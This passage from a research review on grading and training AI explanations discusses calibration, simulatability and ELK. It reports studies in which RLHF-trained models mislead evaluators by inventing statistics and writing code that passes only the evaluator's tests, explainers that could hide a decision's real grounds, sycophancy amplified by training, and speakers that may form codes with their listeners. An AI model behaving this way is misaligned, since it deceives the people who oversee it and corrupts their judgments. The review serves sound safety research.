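Guo and colleagues tested this system on 232 people, who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on the judgments of one demographic group, and the correct answer was the majority view of a much wider set of annotators. Each person judged seven conversations with each kind of help.

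| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings chosen for what they add to the recommendation | 60.9% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| A direct prediction from another model | 48.2% |

The gain was about 11 points compared with no extra help. Shu and colleagues' experiment lacks this comparison. The direct prediction made no difference, even though it carried at least as much information about the right answer. This weakens the suggestion that Shu and colleagues could simply have shown a verdict, since people may ignore one.

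The presence of these findings may also signal that the recommendation is wrong. If the payoff counts only whether a decision is right, findings can improve on the recommendation only in cases where following it leads to a mistake. The training examples would then contain findings for those cases and none for the others, so a reader could learn to distrust the recommendation whenever the system lists anything. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a direct prediction would have revealed the same thing and didn't help, but people may respond more to a hint than to a statement.

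Two physicians also reviewed the system's findings in six heart cases. They thought most of the findings were medically sensible, but one noticed that the system had missed a patient's history of heart problems. An explainer rewarded for what is useful across many patients can leave out a fact that matters for a particular patient.

### Rewarding an accurate degree of belief

Readers often need to know both which answer to choose and how far to trust it. A writer is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the claims they call 60% likely turn out to be true. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extend this to whole paragraphs in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, where a model is calibrated if people who read its text can give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. In their example, a doctor who reads that condition A is 60% likely, and that B or C is possible,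 can weigh treatments better than one who reads a confident wrong diagnosis.

The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer. If the only options are A and not-A, and the reader assigns probability r to A when its true probability is t, the expected reward is t ln r + (1 − t) ln(1 − r). This is highest when r equals t, so text that leaves readers too confident scores worse on average than text that conveys the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

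Band and colleagues first taught the language model Llama 2 7B to express uncertainty. They collected many of its answers to the same request, had another model summarise them, and trained Llama on the summaries. If 90% of the answers made a certain claim, the summary expressed high confidence in it. They then trained Llama on the logarithmic reward, using a simulated reader. People who read the resulting paragraphs made forecasts that were about as accurate as those of people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be correct, but much better calibrated. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies, which weren't part of the training.

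The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the experiment shows that the text conveys suitable levels of confidence to people who rely on it entirely. It doesn't show how people would combine the text with their own judgment, which is where a persuasive tone might do the most harm.

Shu and colleagues use the same logarithm but apply it to the share of readers who decide correctly. The difference matters when the explainer is unsure. Suppose some advice is 70% likely to be right, and the explainer honestly says so. Every sensible reader accepts the advice, and 70% of decisions are correct. Under Band and colleagues' reward, this explanation gets the best possible expected score, because every reader believes the true probability. Under Shu and colleagues' reward, it averages −0.8, because all readers are wrong in 30% of cases, each of which scores −5.

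Vaguer wording that persuades only 70% of readers would average 0.39 under Shu and colleagues' reward, although only 58% of decisions would be correct. They acknowledge that their reward differs from expected accuracy and suggest comparing the two. The example shows that the choice of reward can determine whether an explainer learns to state its uncertainty or to write explanations that lead readers to different decisions.

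Calibration discourages exaggeration, but a calibrated statement needn't include reasons. It can also become outdated. If an explainer learned to call a solver's advice 90% likely to be right and the solver's accuracy then fell to 40%, the explainer's statements would be badly wrong. But anyone who recorded the outcomes could notice the problem by comparing them with the stated 90%.

### Whether better decisions are enough

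If an explanation helps radiologists make better decisions, it may not seem to matter that it misreports the solver's reasons, because patients benefit from the right treatment either way. Guo and colleagues defend a similar view in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, where they value an explanation only by how much it improves decisions.

Their standard can weigh mistakes differently. In one example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Finding a disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy is worth 0, and doing no biopsy is worth something in between. A developer can choose values that reflect the harm of each outcome. The standard is also strict. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. Overall, the explanations did not significantly improve decision quality, which faithfulness scores alone wouldn't have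 revealed.

The same paper gives an example of how an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that counted most in an AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely. The random highlights would rightly earn credit under an accuracy grade for their effect, but anyone who took them for the AI's reasons would be mistaken.

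The defence works only if someone can check decisions against the truth. Shu and colleagues could do so because they knew who had written every text. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, and a hospital may never confirm a diagnosis. Without correct answers, a developer can't calculate an accuracy grade, and nobody can tell when an explainer that once helped people begins to mislead them.

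Even a well-tested explainer can fail when the errors change. In Shu and colleagues' study, all the AI texts came from GPT-5.4, which was told to sound like a casual Reddit user. Hints trained on these texts may lead readers to treat balanced sentences as a mark of AI, which would mislead them about a careful human writer or a newer model that makes deliberate typos. A reader who knows that a verdict rests on balanced sentences can ask whether they are still a good sign of AI, but a hint that merely makes her lean towards "AI" gives her no such reason to examine. Guo and colleagues' system for finding missed information has the same weakness, and they suggest updating it as the recommendations and tasks change.

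An unfaithful explanation can also deprive people of the chance to contest a decision. Suppose a bank's solver rejects a woman's loan application because of her postcode, while the explanation cites a missed payment. She can prove that she made the payment, but her proof doesn't address the real reason for the decision. The explanations can fail her in this way even if they help the bank's staff make better decisions on average.

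An accuracy grade can reward hiding such grounds. If the advice is usually right but staff would reject any advice they knew was based on a postcode, mentioning the postcode makes their decisions less accurate. An explainer that cited missed payments instead would score higher. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students reacted as these staff would to the model that used race and gender.

Guo and colleagues' approach offers an answer to these objections. People also decide whether to appeal against a decision or stop using a solver, and a developer could reward explanations for improving those choices. In one of the paper's examples, people must work out whether a language model's training data included toxic comments. The correct answer is a fact about the model, so they need information about how the model works. In a simulation with another language model as the reader, showing five of the first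 model's internal features raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

But the developer has to know in advance which decisions people will face and have correct answers for them. If the developer rewards an explainer only when a radiologist makes the right diagnosis, the explainer gets no reward for telling her anything that would help her decide when to stop relying on the solver.

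## Rewarding comprehension

If a radiologist learns that an AI mistook a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, she can reject the diagnosis and watch for the same mistake in later patients. An accuracy grade rewards only the first benefit, but a comprehension grade could reward the second.

The reader of an explanation may come to understand the case (the line is a fold of skin) or the solver (it treats lines like this one as a lung's edge). An explanation can teach her about one and not the other. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a user asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The reader learns something true about Morocco but gets a false idea of GPT-4, because it answers no when the user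 asks whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

Conversely, someone can predict a solver's answers without understanding the subject. Suppose a solver reports a collapsed lung whenever it sees a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat one. Someone who knew this could predict its every diagnosis without knowing what a collapsed lung looks like. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) makes the same argument about models of natural phenomena. A model may predict outcomes well, and an explanation may match the model, but neither establishes that the phenomenon works the way the model does.

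The developer also has to choose between asking readers whether they understand and testing them.

### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how a device works, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was larger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. It was strongest for devices with visible parts, perhaps because people mistook seeing the parts for understanding how they work. A reader who rates an explanation while it is still on her screen may make a similar mistake, because she can still consult every step.

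The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021) that other people can exploit the feeling of clarity. Nobody can investigate everything, so we use the sense that a matter has become clear as a signal to stop investigating. The signal is usually decent, because real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and explain them to others. But someone who wants us to adopt a system of ideas can design it to make these things easy. Such a person has an advantage over an honest teacher, because the system doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical targets of bureaucracies.

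An explainer trained on clarity ratings could produce the same result without anyone intending it. If a solver weighed 40 features to reach a diagnosis, a single invented reason would probably feel clearer than the truth, and training would reward it. The reader would then have less reason to check the explanation, because she would feel she already understood.

### Ratings compared with decisions

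*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured both ratings and decisions for the same explanations. Participants judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four photographs of meals it classed as similar. Both kinds of explanation could expose a mistake. The list for a plate of apples and beets might include avocado and bacon, and the photographs for churros with chocolate might show sweet potato fries.

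In one experiment, 102 people made these judgments. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. The explanations used examples for half of the meals and ingredients for the other half. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer.

| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
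| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by, after making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by, after making predictions | 62% | 38% |

Because each decision had two options, discernment can be calculated from the first two rows as 41 points with examples and 29 with ingredients. Yet most of the people who made decisions preferred the ingredients, trusted them more and found them more helpful. They rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations about equally for both. Grading explanations by how well people felt they understood would therefore not have shown the difference, and grading by helpfulness ratings would have trained the explainer to write ingredient lists.

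The ratings did track accuracy to some extent. People felt they understood the AI slightly better with explanations than without (3.84 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). Each person saw only about three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

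The prediction experiment is also a reason to be cautious about tests, because people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. Someone who has to predict an AI's answer must study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it. Another 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as most of the predictors had. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay more attention. A test that makes people study an explanation may therefore overestimate what they take from it at work.

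Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ordinary explanations with three designs meant to make people pay attention while making decisions. One design made participants decide before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait for the advice, and the third made them ask for it. In a study of 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with explanations alone, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An explainer controls only the wording, but wording can also make readers do some work, as Shu and colleagues' "Look for" hints do. Training on ratings would tend to remove such wording.

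### Predicting what the solver will do

A comprehension test of the solver measures simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The plain score is the share of outputs the observer predicts correctly after reading the explanations. If the observer predicts the output for the same case the explanation describes, an explainer can get a perfect score by stating the output, as in "the model diagnosed pneumonia".

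Hase and colleagues' correction for this label leakage measures how much the explanation improves on predictions from the case alone, and gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

Leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking)

Suppose an observer who sees only the scans correctly predicts 70 of a solver's 100 diagnoses. One explainer reveals the diagnosis in 80 cases and writes something misleading in the other 20. Another reveals it in 20 cases and writes something helpful in the other 80.

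| Explainer | Predicted when leaking | Predicted when not leaking | Plain score | Leakage-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gives away the answer | 80 of 80 (gain of 30 points) | 10 of 20 (loss of 20 points) | 90% | 5 |
| Mostly gives helpful reasons | 20 of 20 (gain of 30 points) | 68 of 80 (gain of 15 points) | 88% | 22.5 |

The plain score favours the first explainer, and the adjusted score clearly favours the second.

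The two scores also diverged in practice. In a task about how one sentence relates to another, an observer could predict 99.97% of one model's outputs using its explanations, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points, about the same as for explanations written by people. For another model, the observer predicted 93.7% of outputs and the adjusted score was −15.8, because the explanations that didn't leak the output tended to mislead the observer. The observer was a language model. When three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples, their adjusted scores agreed only moderately with the observer's, so it was an imperfect substitute for a person.

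Hase and colleagues also collected 902 quality ratings from crowd workers. The ratings were only weakly related to the leakage-adjusted score. Their best predictor was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. An explainer trained on such ratings could therefore earn higher ratings by restating the answer.

Counterfactual simulatability avoids the most obvious kind of leakage by testing the explanation on a different case. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. People judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers compared the implied answers with the model's actual answers. The share that matched, which they call precision, was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. As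 a check, they made a model explain the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

Precision didn't correlate with plausibility, which people judged by whether an explanation was factually correct and coherent. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval might not make explanations more precise. If only precision counted, an explainer could raise its score by giving narrower explanations. "Muslims do not consume pork" implies answers to fewer questions than "humans do not consume meat", so it has fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers therefore also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation answers more varied questions.

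These results come from models of 2023, and a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because people might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply the missing comparison for 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs were real records that differed in at most two features. A model answered and explained one case, and five other language models predicted its answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

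(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is one third. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the models scored between 11% and 37%. Scores varied widely by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

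In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation. They were no more common when the two differed in race or sex, where one might expect a model to hide its reasoning. Mayne and colleagues think these failures mainly reflect how hard it is to put complicated reasoning into words. The observers in this study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used people as well and, according to Mayne and colleagues, also found that explanations helped.

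### Training on the observer's predictions

*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, 2026) uses a prediction test as the reward for training an explainer called OPeX. OPeX learns by the same kind of group comparison that Shu and colleagues use, and its score has two parts. Recoverability measures how well an explanation lets someone reconstruct a model's predictions on examples the explainer has seen, and simulatability measures how well it lets them predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

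The second part matters because an explainer could earn the first by just listing decisions. "Ann was approved and Bob was refused" reproduces two decisions but is no help in predicting Carol's. An explanation that helps predict new decisions has to contain something like a rule.

After training, OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, so predictions based on its explanations were still wrong for roughly one new input in seven. It outperformed larger models, including GPT-4o, and explanations written by people. This training needs far more predictions than volunteers could reasonably supply, so a program presumably makes them. In user studies, people predicted the model's classifications 15% more accurately with OPeX's explanations than with strong alternatives.

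Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, train the explainer and its audience together. They start with a finished image classifier, such as one that names the species of a bird. A speaker sees the classifier's internal representation of a photograph and produces a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, such as "yellow belly: yes". A listener sees only those claims and guesses which species the classifier named. The listener in training is a neural network. Both begin with random settings, and then the program repeats four steps:

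1. The speaker produces four lists of claims for each photograph.
2. The program ranks the lists by how many of their claims are true of the photograph and by how much probability the listener gives to the classifier's answer.
3. The program adjusts the speaker so that it becomes more likely to produce the higher-ranked list in each pair.
4. The listener practises on new lists from the improved speaker.

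The ranking score is

(true "yes" claims + 0.4 × true "no" claims) / number of claims + 0.2 × listener's probability for the classifier's answer

"No" claims count for less because most features are absent from most birds, which makes such claims easy to get right. For comparison, Teneggi and colleagues trained another speaker with the listener's term set to zero, so only the truth of the claims mattered. The table shows how often the neural listener correctly guessed the classifier's answer.

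| Images | Possible answers | Speaker trained for truth only | Speaker trained for truth and the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Everyday objects | 300 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

A true statement may not help a listener, since "black eye: yes" is true of many birds. The method can also adapt to its audience. When the researchers simulated listeners who preferred either medical terms or everyday words, the speaker learned to describe X-rays in the preferred vocabulary without making the listener less accurate.

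To test whether people benefit too, the researchers asked 40 participants to identify birds from five species by reading lists of claims, without seeing the photographs. People did better overall with speakers trained for a listener, but the neural listener's results didn't always predict what people would understand. The neural listener correctly identified every American goldfinch, while people given claims from the same speaker identified 52%. Those claims mentioned a yellow belly but not the black wings and forehead that distinguish a goldfinch from a Wilson's warbler, which is also yellow. With claims from the speaker trained only for truth, people identified 6% of goldfinches, below the 20% expected from guessing, so a list of true claims can mislead people. The researchers had picked species that the neural listener identified easily, so people might do worse on others.

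This reward gives points for explanations that let the listener work out the answer without seeing the case, which Hase and colleagues penalised in training. The fixed vocabulary stops the speaker from naming the species, but the speaker could still use a standard list of claims as a code for each one. The bird results show signs of this. The claims for different photographs of the same species became more alike than the photographs' own annotations, and Teneggi and colleagues suggest that the speaker may cooperate with the listener by settling on a constant explanation for each label. In the X-ray task, training the speaker with this reward also made its claims somewhat less accurate.

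### Passing the test for the wrong reasons

Unlike the other grades, a good prediction test can distinguish a faithful reason from an invented one even when both lead to the same decision. Suppose one explanation points the radiologist to the fold of skin, and another describes an imaginary pocket of air. If she must then predict the diagnosis for a scan with a similar fold and no air, only the first explanation helps, so it is rewarded even though it led her to reject the advice.

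But an explanation can still pass while giving the wrong reasons. A bird classifier might recognise goldfinches by the thistles they often feed on. The speaker's vocabulary covers only features of birds, so the speaker might produce "yellow belly, black wings". Both claims are true, and the listener correctly guesses "goldfinch", but neither feature affected the classifier. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the reward for truth, their speaker is free to make any claims, and distinguish their method from ones that look for the concepts a classifier uses.

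Testing on new photographs helps only a little if those photographs have the same pattern. If thistles appear in 95 of 100 new photographs of goldfinches, a reader who expects the classifier to respond to yellow bellies and black wings will predict it correctly in 95. An explanation that mentioned thistles would let her predict all 100, so the true explanation would score only five points higher than the false one. Photographs of goldfinches on a lawn with no thistles would expose the false explanation, because a reader who believed it would be wrong about every one. Such features often occur together in real cases, and Lakkaraju and Bastani exploited this when they hid a model's use of race.

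Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes scored 28 to 33%, compared with 30 to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. But the substitutes still got about nine tenths of the score, although the models that wrote them had no access to how the other model had reached its answer. Training on this score could improve the self-knowledge in explanations, or it could just produce better guesses about how models usually behave.

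False details may also escape notice when the overall description is right. Researchers have trained models to describe another model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and graded each description by how well a separate model could reconstruct the activations from it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that descriptions from one such system allowed much better reconstruction than chance, although only about 2% of their specific claims affected the result. A false claim that doesn't change the reconstruction doesn't lower the grade. Prediction tests have the same weakness. An explainer can invent the detail that the solver considered the size of the heart when diagnosing an X-ray, and it loses no reward if no test case depends on the heart.

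The choice of test cases can also reward persuasion. If readers can work out the right answer themselves, telling them that the solver is very reliable will help them predict its answers, because they can predict that it will always be right. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction experiment, where people could see the true fat content, this strategy would have scored 75%, well above the 64% participants achieved. A developer can make the strategy useless by taking half of the test cases from the solver's errors.

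Malladi and Srivastava reward what they call behavioural faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects and predicts what a model does. A test covers only some inputs, and the explainer is rewarded only on those, so a difference between the stated and the real reasons could still matter in practice. One could reasonably argue that it would not matter if the explanation predicted the solver's answer to every possible input.

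In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. If they had changed only the weather or the colour of the car, it might well have kept going straight, and its explanation would have passed the test.

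## When a human verdict stands in for the correct answer

A hospital can't grade the accuracy of diagnoses it never confirms. It could instead ask a senior radiologist to read the solver's diagnosis and the explanation, then mark the diagnosis right or wrong. Her verdict would stand in for the correct answer, and the model would earn a reward whenever she approved.

This grade has the same formula as an agreement grade, though the developer might still call it an accuracy grade. If p is the share of diagnoses that are right, and she approves a share h of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the reward is again ph + (1 − p)f. Because her verdict is used as the correct answer, each wrong diagnosis she approves raises the grade, when it would lower a grade based on known answers.

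A model that both diagnoses and explains can also increase its reward by getting more diagnoses right. If p, the share of diagnoses that are right, rises by e, the reward rises by (h − f)e, where h and f are the judge's approval rates for right and wrong diagnoses. Suppose she approves 80% of right diagnoses and 50% of wrong ones. Ten more right diagnoses in every hundred would raise her overall approval rate by three points, while wording that made her ten points more likely to approve any diagnosis would raise it by ten. If she approved 95% of right diagnoses and 5% of wrong ones, the ten extra right diagnoses would raise it by nine points. If she approved right and wrong diagnoses equally often, they would not raise it at all.

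Developers usually train on a reward model's scores instead of live human verdicts, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns the judges' errors, may add its own, and can use only the information the developer gives it.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the label

A model can learn to repeat a judge's mistakes even if the judge never reads an explanation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls many devices and uses them in sequences too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose videos look best to them.

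Some sequences replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor can forecast the misleading video only if it has somehow worked out what really happens in the vault. The researchers therefore propose adding a second output, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People watch videos, write down the answers, and a training program rewards the reporter for matching them. The trouble comes in steps:

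1. People can label only what they can work out from the video and the list of actions.
2. One reporter that fits their labels is the direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
3. Another is the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.
4. Wherever the labeller is right, both give the same answer and earn the same score.
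5. Wherever the labeller is wrong, the human simulator matches the label and the direct translator doesn't.

Suppose people label 1,000 videos, and 20 of them show a fake that nobody notices.

| What happened | Videos | Labeller's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stayed | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly gone | 80 | No | No | No |
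| Convincing fake | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |

The direct translator matches 980 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the developer throws out the 20 doubtful videos, both match all 980 remaining labels, and the labels no longer favour either. If a stronger vault AI then leaves a fake in 300 of its next 1,000 plans, the translator reports all 300 thefts, while the simulator reports each time that the diamond is safe.

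Better labels rule out some reporters that imitate human judgment, but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and label the results. She knows which of a hundred software weaknesses she exploited, and an observer may not think of that one. Training would therefore penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a very thorough observer who checks all hundred. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but the predictor might learn faster in training than the assistants can teach people.

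The developer could also reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state, an idea the Alignment Research Center examines in *ELK prize results*. But a reporter could earn this reward without being more honest, by using that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video.

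Christiano and colleagues argue only that training could produce the human simulator. They want a training method that works in the worst case, so they count any plausible failure against a proposal. They acknowledge that translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer. They also set labelling mistakes aside for most of their report, because even with perfect labels, training could produce either a translator or a human simulator.

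An explainer is in a worse position than the reporter. The vault's labellers decide without reading the reporter's answer, so the reporter can only copy their mistakes, whereas a judge who reads an explanation before deciding may make new mistakes because of it. A developer can avoid this by collecting the judge's verdict before she reads the explanation, though the model could still learn to predict the errors she makes unaided.

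The other difficulty is that labellers can't see whether an explanation is faithful the way they can usually see whether a diamond is on a pedestal. Nobody can look at an X-ray and see which part of it produced the solver's diagnosis, so a labeller's verdict on faithfulness would measure plausibility instead, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out.

### How training enlarges a bias

If judges slightly favour the wrong answer, training can amplify that bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is mistaken. The paper shows that the direction of change depends on the covariance, in the model's answers before training, between endorsing the user's belief and the reward. To a first approximation, sycophancy increases if answers that endorse the user's belief receive a higher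 average reward than those that don't.

If each answer either endorses the user's belief or doesn't, the covariance between endorsement and reward is q(1 − q) times the difference in average reward, where q is the share of answers that endorse it. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, and these receive 0.1 more reward on average than the answers that correct it. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021. Because this is positive, training initially makes endorsement more common. A smaller gap would slow the change but not reverse it. The same calculation applies to any feature of an answer, such as a confident tone that received slightly more reward than a hesitant one.

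Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with the user from the reward. They derive the penalty that keeps sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. A developer could presumably penalise a confident tone the same way, but would have to know in advance which feature to target.

### Evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested on two tasks whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote Python programs to solve problems it was given.

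For reading, the researchers used two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. For programming, a pilot study had found that evaluators checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

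Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and the passage on screen. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after |
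|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The increases in the paper's summary, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. Evaluators approved wrong answers at least one and a half times as often after training as before. Their overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points, although the answers' accuracy barely improved.

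With the general reward model, about half of the answers were right both before and after training. When exactly half are right, discernment equals one minus twice the error rate, so it fell from roughly 18 points to roughly 4. The evaluators had almost stopped telling right answers from wrong ones. Less effort doesn't explain the drop, because they used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

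The evaluators' comments and the model's answers suggest what training changed. In one reading example, the trained model invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, but after training its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, contradictions like these helped readers notice that an answer was wrong. Training removed many of these contradictions without correcting the answers.

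The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the models' arguments became less convincing, presumably because the training didn't reward convincing arguments, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

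### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training on the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could not check an answer against the text, so they could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded. In the terms above, h and f were nearly equal, and the model gained almost nothing by being right.

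The model in training rarely saw enough of the story to work out the right answer. The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), while the average story has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer. When they reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

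They then fixed the setting that used general preferences. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

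A further run kept the new model and instructions but used the shortened stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions had been enough to remove that decline, which suggests that this part of the original result was fragile.

The original authors replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate realistic supervision by people who have only a few minutes and can't check every answer against a long story. They added that common training software shortens texts, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither limitation and presents the set-up as standard practice. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs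 without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it. Few readers would therefore have noticed that the reward model lacked the story.

The reply has some merit, because three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens. But it is long enough for a person with the passage to look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The judges in the earlier study cited as a precedent also lacked the full story, but they had a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

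The critique doesn't undermine the human results, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment shows that training against a judge that can't check an answer can produce arguments that mislead people who can partly check it. It is much weaker evidence about training in which the reward model is given the relevant material.

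The repaired run also doesn't rule out that wrong answers became more convincing. Accuracy can rise while people approve a larger share of the remaining errors, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't rerun the programming task, or the reading task with the other reward model. They did find that about a third of the programming problems were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. These flaws seem less damaging than a missing story, because the programming reward was still based on running real tests.

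Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

### Claims that a customer can't check

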